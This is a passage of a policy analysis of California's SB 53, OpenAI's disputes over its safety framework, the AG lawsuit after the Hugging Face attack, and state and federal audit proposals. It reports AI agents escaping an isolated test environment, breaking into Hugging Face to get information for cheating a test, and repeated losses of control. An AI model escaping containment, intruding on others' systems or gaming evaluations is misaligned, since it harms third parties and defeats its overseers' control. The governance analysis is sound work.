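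A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, and the response to serious incidents. Another is the risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. For each subject, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it. The statute does not specify how dangerous a model may be or how well the safeguards must work. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer could apparently satisfy the item on outside evaluators by writing that it consults them whenever its own staff see a need.

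SB 53 binds developers mainly by requiring them to "comply with" their own safety frameworks. A developer that ignores its framework now breaks the law, whereas before 2026 it mainly risked embarrassment. The developer may still change the framework without official approval or advance notice. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

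When large developers release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, broadly approves of the law in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, but worries that these summaries could become a formality unless officials analyse them and learn from them.

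Developers may not make misleading public statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither rule applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as they explain why and keep the full version for five years.

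Outsiders will often struggle to tell whether a company has followed its framework, so the law relies partly on employees. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

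However, only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents count as covered employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, but this helps little because SB 53 makes so little dangerous conduct illegal. Neither law protects that engineer for reporting a reckless experiment that breaks no law and no promise in the developer's framework.

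Only the attorney general can sue for fines, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on its severity. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or for making a prohibited statement. According to the California State Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million and limited some types of reportable incident to cases of actual harm.

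### The incentive to promise less

Suppose one developer commits in its framework to having outside experts test every new model for four weeks before release. A rival commits in its own framework to "consider external testing where appropriate". Both release a model after one week of outside testing. The first developer has broken the law and the rival has not, although both took the same care. Even if the first developer had tested for three weeks, and so taken more care than its rival, it would still be the only one in violation.

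The size of this incentive depends on the fines. If a framework had 20 precise commitments, each with a 5% chance per year that the company breaks it and the attorney general proves it, the company should expect one violation a year and at most $1 million in fines. Rewriting 15 of the commitments so vaguely that nobody could prove a breach would reduce its expected fines to at most $250,000. The $750,000 saved is no more than 0.15% of revenue for any company large enough to face the fines. The low cap on fines therefore makes the law a weak deterrent, but it also keeps the reward for vagueness small. Lawyers' fees, bad publicity and the use of a broken promise as evidence in other lawsuits probably matter more to a developer than the fine.

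Developers also have reasons to make stronger commitments. Customers and prospective employees may prefer companies that do, and publication lets watchdogs compare frameworks. A company that weakens a commitment has to publish its reasons. But a company that was vague from the start has nothing to explain, and one considering a precise commitment knows that it could only withdraw it publicly. The law is less than a year old, so it is too early to tell whether it has made frameworks vaguer.

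Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, has said that SB 53 requires companies, at a minimum, to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". He said this while accusing OpenAI of failing to meet that minimum.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework calls for special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards, which are separate from those against criminal misuse, are meant to stop the model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or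 hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

OpenAI argued that the framework did not require the safeguards for this model, without claiming that they were in place. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and cited the safety report it had published with the model. According to that report, the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

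This defence works only if OpenAI is right about both the rule and the model. On the rule, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that he had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. He thought OpenAI should have admitted that it had not followed its plan, or updated it before the release. The Midas Project similarly argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it first.

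OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure the model's long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its staff, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also advertised the new model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This doesn't quite contradict the company's defence, since the announcement also describes a user steering the model as it works. But the defence depends heavily on where OpenAI drew the line between a long task and long-range autonomy.

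The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. No public case over the release appears to have followed.

### Who should decide what a promise means

OpenAI's staff know best what they meant by the wording, but they also had a model ready to sell, and a company in that position tends to favor the reading that lets it release the model. If a developer's own reading were final, it could settle any dispute by explaining what it had intended, and the duty to comply with its framework would mean very little.

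Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. Reading safety frameworks the same way would make vague drafting risky for developers. But a developer that expected courts to interpret its promises broadly would have another reason to make fewer of them. A judge might also hesitate to fine a company for breaking a rule that reasonable people could read in two ways.

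Under SB 53, a court would decide whether OpenAI broke the law, and only if the attorney general sued. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith from its ban on misleading statements, but it has no such exemption from the duty to comply with one's framework. So a court could find that OpenAI had not complied with its framework even if it honestly believed it had.

OpenAI's explanation may also have changed the framework. If the condition about autonomy was new, it may have been a material modification, which OpenAI would have had to publish with a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't require a developer to publish a change before relying on it, so a company could relax a safeguard on the day it releases a model and publish the change and its justification a month later.

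A better arrangement would let developers clarify their frameworks for future models but hold them to an ordinary reader's understanding of the original text for any model released before the clarification. Someone would have to ask developers for clarity early. The EU's AI Office receives each signatory's full framework and can send it back with questions. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of risk assessments and reviews incident reports, but no state agency has the job of reading a framework and telling the developer which sentences are too vague to enforce.

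### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. They obtained information that would have helped them cheat in the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity. California later alleged that about 700 agents took part over about two and a half days.

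SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. To qualify, an event must fit at least one of four definitions.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | How the Hugging Face attack compares |
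|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | An unsupervised cyberattack is on the statute's list, but there were no reports of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported death or injury |
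| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The fourth definition comes closest because it requires no injury. The test was meant to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for deliberate tests might not apply. But escaping from an environment isn't necessarily deception, and the statute gives no measure of "materially increased" risk. The developer judges both points first, because it decides whether to file a report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state agreed that the incident fell below the threshold.

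The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar break-ins by their own systems, and Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either, according to Mission Local. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, lists a serious cybersecurity breach as a reason to report even if nobody is hurt, although developers may dispute whether EU law applies to models that are still being tested.

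*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The statute's text supports this less clearly. A developer's framework must address the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use, and the developer must follow its framework. If OpenAI had promised a particular level of containment for such tests in its framework and not provided it, the attorney general could have sued whether or not the incident was reportable. Much would depend on whether a test counts as "internal use" and on how much OpenAI had promised about testing. If it had promised little, it could lose control of hundreds of agents without violating the framework.

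### The attorney general's lawsuit

The legislature found in SB 53 that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the sections that follow contain no general duty to do so. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, using older laws to try to impose something close to that duty.

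IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one of them under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In that claim, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped.

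The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The court must weigh the harm against the benefit. According to IBTimes UK, the state believes that the danger unsafe tests pose to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs the tests' benefits to society.

To support both claims, the state argues in its complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also noted OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing at least 80 times, including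 in the Hugging Face attack. That figure came from OpenAI, and not all of the incidents were cyberattacks.

Accounts of the complaint do not describe a separate claim under SB 53. The law could still matter, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53's duties also add to those in other laws rather than replacing them, so OpenAI cannot argue that following its framework, or having no duty to report, settles the case. But the state's two main claims do not depend on SB 53, and Bonta can rely on them without having to prove that the company broke one of its own promises.

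Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, far less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. The penalties could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement, or every person who relied on one. Even then, the court orders would probably matter more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size.

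OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July and to its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. But the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, in a passage that The Vanguard USA quotes from CyberScoop. No court had ruled on any of the allegations by early December.

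### A broad duty or a specific one

One advantage of a broad duty is that nobody has to predict the harm. Under SB 53, loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, or involves a certain kind of deception, and the first large case fitted these definitions badly. A court hearing a nuisance claim can instead consider whether the testing was unreasonably dangerous, whatever form the danger took. It can also act before the worst outcome happens. The Hugging Face attack apparently injured no one, but it gave the state enough evidence to ask for an order against future risks.

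The nuisance claim also reduces the advantage of a vague framework. A developer that never promised to isolate its tests has no such promise to break, but a court can still find that its tests endangered the public. The claim about misleading statements, by contrast, gives developers another reason to keep their safety statements few and general, because it can succeed only if the company made such statements.

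The main drawback is that a developer may not learn what the duty requires until after something has gone wrong. Before July 2026, an OpenAI engineer who wanted to obey nuisance law could not have looked up how many monitors a hacking test needed. A judge will have to work this out from the testimony of competing experts, possibly years after the models have become obsolete. It is also easy to overestimate how predictable an accident was once it has happened. Under a specific duty, such as a requirement that a person review every alert from a hacking test within an hour, the engineer knows what to do, and an inspector can check compliance before an accident happens.

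But specific duties can leave out important safeguards. OpenAI's test environment was already supposed to be isolated, so a rule requiring isolation might have changed nothing unless it also required someone to check that the isolation worked. A court would at least examine whether it had worked.

Lawsuits also depend on information the defendant may prefer to keep private. OpenAI disclosed the attack on its own initiative and told the state about the other losses of control, and other developers will have noticed that Bonta then cited both against it. Coglianese and Lazer found the same problem in their model of planning, where a firm that expects to pay for whatever it discovers has a reason not to look. A duty to report helps because it makes failing to report an offence too. It works best when the definitions are clear enough that a developer cannot easily conclude that an incident falls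 outside them.

A lawsuit is also a poor way of holding rivals to a common goal. Pusateri has a point about fairness, which also matters for safety, although his complaint doesn't show that OpenAI's testing was safe, since every lab could be careless at once. An order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Meta, which had disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI would have to pay for slower and better-guarded tests, while its competitors could choose whether to do the same. They might do so to avoid being sued next, but a statute would bind all of the companies at once.

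### Proposals to change the law

OpenAI asked for such a change on 21 August, three months before the lawsuit, when its global affairs team called for SB 53 to cover models in training or evaluation more fully. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

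Several outlets presented this as a reversal, because OpenAI had opposed the law. Diario TI is more cautious, noting that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom argued for aligning state rules with federal and international ones but did not name SB 53.

The proposal would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But it defines a serious incident by harm to another organisation, so it would not cover agents taking over the developer's own computers, which Bonta alleges also happened at OpenAI. As quoted, it would also require monitoring but does not mention reporting the results to the state, so a developer could comply without telling anyone what it found.

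Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and made developers more clearly liable for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho's outlet that choosing the narrower bill, SB 53, had been a mistake. In response, Newsom's spokeswoman, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

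From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who the law covers. The statute does not require a similar review of the definition of a critical safety incident, which the Hugging Face attack showed to be too narrow. The legislature would have to make any change to these definitions.

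On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules within two months. He also asked them to consider expanding the definition of critical safety incidents to include losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. In October an Assembly committee held a hearing on how SB 53 was working, where its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, adds that Anthropic had written to Newsom that month to support letting courts block AI programs that pose severe risks.

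The recommendations came out on 18 November, two days after Bonta sued. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they call for the state to set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, instead of letting companies set their own. Developers would report more kinds of incident and would need a tested way to shut their models down, which the state could order them to use in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Independent bodies would test models during training, before release and afterwards. New York, Illinois and members of Congress have pursued different forms of this idea.

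Baseline standards would most directly address the incentive to promise less. A developer could still write a vague framework, but neither it nor its rivals could promise less than the baseline. The state would then have to decide how much containment, testing and monitoring is enough, which SB 53 avoided doing. A general requirement such as "appropriate safeguards" would again leave most of that decision to developers, while a list of required methods would soon be out of date. A middle option would be a performance standard, such as a test that each developer's containment has to pass.

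None of this was law by early December. KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* reported that Newsom, who leaves office in January, planned another executive order the following week to prepare agencies for bills the legislature had not yet passed. Until those bills pass, a developer whose agents break into another company without hurting anyone may have no duty under SB 53 to report the break-in.

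## New York, Illinois and federal drafts: who checks the developer's work

When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, it had to rely on public documents, while OpenAI held the internal records that might have settled the dispute. A *third-party audit*, in which an outside body checks a developer's safety work, could partly make up for this lack of access. Illinois passed the first American law to require such audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. New York dropped the idea, and two competing versions have reached Congress.

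### What an outside checker can find out

An inspector can use the same checklist at every company if the law prescribes a method, but if companies choose their own methods, whoever checks them has to learn what each one promised and then needs access to its staff, records and systems to see what it did. Officials could do this themselves, as the EU's AI Office has begun to. Lawmakers who turn to private auditors probably expect outside firms to hire people with the right skills faster than a government can.

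An auditor can be asked to check whether a developer's safety plan exists, whether the developer followed it, and whether it is good enough. If the plan promises four weeks of outside testing before each release, anyone can confirm from the developer's website that the promise exists. Whether the developer kept it is also a question of fact, but to answer it an auditor needs the contracts, the test logs and interviews with the people who ran the tests. Deciding whether four weeks is long enough to find a dangerous ability requires a judgement about risk, and for that the auditor needs a standard for how much testing is enough.

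A compliance audit checks only whether a company followed its plan, so it is no stronger than the plan. If a company promises only to consider outside testing where appropriate, an honest auditor will have to pass it even if it did no outside testing, as long as someone considered it. California's SB 53 created an incentive for companies to promise less, and compliance audits may strengthen that incentive by making a company more likely to be caught breaking a precise promise. Vague promises would count against a company only if someone assessed whether the plan itself was adequate.

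### New York drops the audit

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They bring the law close to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

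An early version of the bill required yearly outside audits, but the final law does not. As in California, a large developer only has to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate".

New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). California has no such office. The New York office might press developers for more detail about their outside testing, but it will have no yearly audit report to review.

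### Illinois requires a compliance audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks compliance with the Act and assesses the company's internal controls. Lawmakers had doubted whether enough auditors existed. One of them, Daniel Didech, told Rewind 93.5, in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work, so "we were comfortable keeping it in the bill". After Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns, the legislature clarified the auditors' qualifications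 and the protection of company secrets, and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, sets detailed rules for auditing developers. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which are well established for company accounts but not for AI safety. It must also have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

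The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The auditor must also disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest in the report, which the lead auditor must sign.

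Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. But the attorney general would need some evidence to start a lawsuit, and the developer could redact the most useful passages as trade secrets or security risks. The developer must describe and justify its redactions, but only as far as those same concerns allow.

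A developer that skips the audit or ignores its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. An unfavourable audit report carries no automatic penalty, but the attorney general could use it as evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois also gives employees more ways to report violations than California, while New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions. Employees could help an auditor who has seen only the paperwork, for example by revealing that a test never took place.

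An Illinois audit thus checks whether a company has a plan and followed it, but not whether the plan is any good. Such an audit would still have been useful in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because an auditor with access to OpenAI's records and no model to sell would have had to state in writing whether the framework required the missing safeguards.

### The federal bill adds a judgement of adequacy

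On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists greater uniformity among the reasons they gave for it. The draft came soon after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, and IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the federal audit provisions as a dramatic expansion of the idea in the Illinois bill. The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

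The federal draft's preemption of state laws drew much of the criticism. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

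On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. Scott Franklin, one of the four, defended it in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* as focused "only on the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets separate checks for compliance and adequacy. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit under rules much like those in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its framework, governance,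 monitoring and safeguards are adequate.

Unlike Article 55 of the EU's AI Act or SB 53, the bill states how much mitigation is enough. A model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This standard is clear, but applying it requires a probability that nobody knows how to measure. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss is 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. A verifier who put the chance at 3% would expect a loss of $300 billion and fail the model.

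The verifier would report at least every six months, to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, which would leave the developer less room to negotiate over unfavorable findings. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the response is adequate. Officials could read the unredacted report and order extra assessments, for instance after an incident or to reproduce a finding. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

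Refusing to hire a verifier or give it access could cost a developer up to $1 million per day. The bill sets no separate fine for rejecting the verifier's recommendations, though Commerce could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

The federal bill would bar states, with no end date, from enforcing their own laws that impose new obligations on developers for transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

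According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so unless this one passes before January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's draft removes the licence

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework calling for mandatory independent testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block dangerous ones (Quartz, 2026). On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill based on that framework, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic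 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluator. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

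Bullock, who had criticised the June congressional draft, objected that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". He also asked whether Anthropic, which might trust itself to pick a good auditor, would trust OpenAI to do the same. His remarks appear in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi. The question about OpenAI matters because a careful developer gains little from hiring a strict evaluator if its competitors can hire lenient ones.

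Bullock also called the bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had offered. He noted that evaluators would work on a continuing basis and have better access to information than under the FRONTIER Act. He could see a case for weaker government powers if one did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Anthropic had some reason for distrust. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

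This explains the limits on blocking models better than it explains the lack of a licence for evaluators. A government might abuse a licensing power by favouring pliable evaluators or punishing critical ones, but Congress could guard against that with an independent licensing board. Without licensing, nobody is responsible for rejecting an evaluator that approves everything.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping" and would soon propose requirements for evaluators. He also said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The company promised to rewrite the parts of its draft bill that override state law.

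| | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside check** | None required | Yearly audit | Yearly audit, plus six-monthly assessments for the very largest developers | Periodic evaluations |
| **What it covers** | Not applicable | Compliance | Compliance and adequacy | Catastrophic risk from models and company practices |
| **Who may do it** | Not applicable | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | The same for audits; licensed verifiers for assessments | Registered evaluators that certify themselves |
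| **Status** | Takes effect January 2027 | Audits start in January 2028 | Pending in a House committee in September 2026 | Draft; Anthropic promised changes in October 2026 |

### A market in regulators

The FRONTIER Act's use of licensed verifiers resembles a proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and propose that private companies write them under government control.

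The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents for driverless cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators but may choose which. The regulator sets detailed requirements for its clients, monitors them and penalises those that don't comply. The government then mainly oversees the regulators, and suspends or revokes the licence of any whose clients are not achieving the outcomes.

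In effect, the government applies a performance standard to the private regulator rather than to the AI company. Hadfield and Clark hope that private regulators will compete to find cheaper and better ways to reach the same level of safety. A regulator that invents a quick, reliable test could win customers without lowering its standards. Private regulators could also pay engineers more than a government agency can.

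Like Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the FRONTIER Act requires developers to hire a licensed verifier, but it gives verifiers less authority. They assess a developer's own framework and recommend changes, whereas Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could impose requirements. Anthropic's draft requires developers to hire an evaluator but does not require the evaluator to be licensed. Licensing is the main protection against lenient regulators in the scheme that Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, helped design.

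### Choosing the most lenient

A company that must hire a regulator has a reason to prefer an undemanding one. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger and rely on the government to revoke the licences of regulators that compete by lowering their standards. Whether that threat works depends on how likely the government is to notice the lower standards.

Suppose a verifier has four clients that each pay it $10 million a year. It finds a serious weakness at one of them and expects a 50% chance of losing that client if it reports the problem. Reporting would therefore cost it $5 million in expected revenue. If it stays silent and the government finds out, it loses its licence and the whole $40 million. Counting only one year's revenue, the verifier does better by staying silent if the chance of discovery is below 12.5%, because 0.125 × $40 million is $5 million. The government might well notice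 a lenient verifier within a year or two when it can check accident rates, as with driverless cars, but it might not notice for decades when the risk is a catastrophe that may never happen.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to make poor assessments more likely to be discovered. The Commerce Department could order a second assessment to check the first. It would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved failed the standard, unless the verifier had reported the failure and recommended adequate fixes that the developer did not make. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those for wilful misconduct. This protection removes one reason for verifiers to be careful, though it may be necessary to persuade anyone to take on the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt any auditing firm.

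Revoking a licence could be awkward too. If only three organisations were qualified to assess the largest developers, revoking one's licence would leave its clients without a verifier and the other two with more work than they could handle, and all three would know this. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many verifiers there are and how independent they remain.

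Official recognition alone does not make a checker reliable, as the credit-rating agencies showed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A bank that disliked the rating one agency was likely to give could approach another. The US government formally recognised the leading agencies, and financial rules relied on their ratings, but many securities with the highest rating later lost much of their value. An AI developer could shop around for a verifier in much the same way.

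Other incentives favor strict verification. A developer selling to hospitals or banks may want a verifier with a strict reputation, because its customers would trust the approval more. The large accounting firms that Didech mentioned also have other business that a reputation for lax checks could hurt. These incentives are probably weakest for the developer that most needs checking, because it has the most to lose from a strict verifier.

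### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether changing these incentives works comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for two years. The others kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

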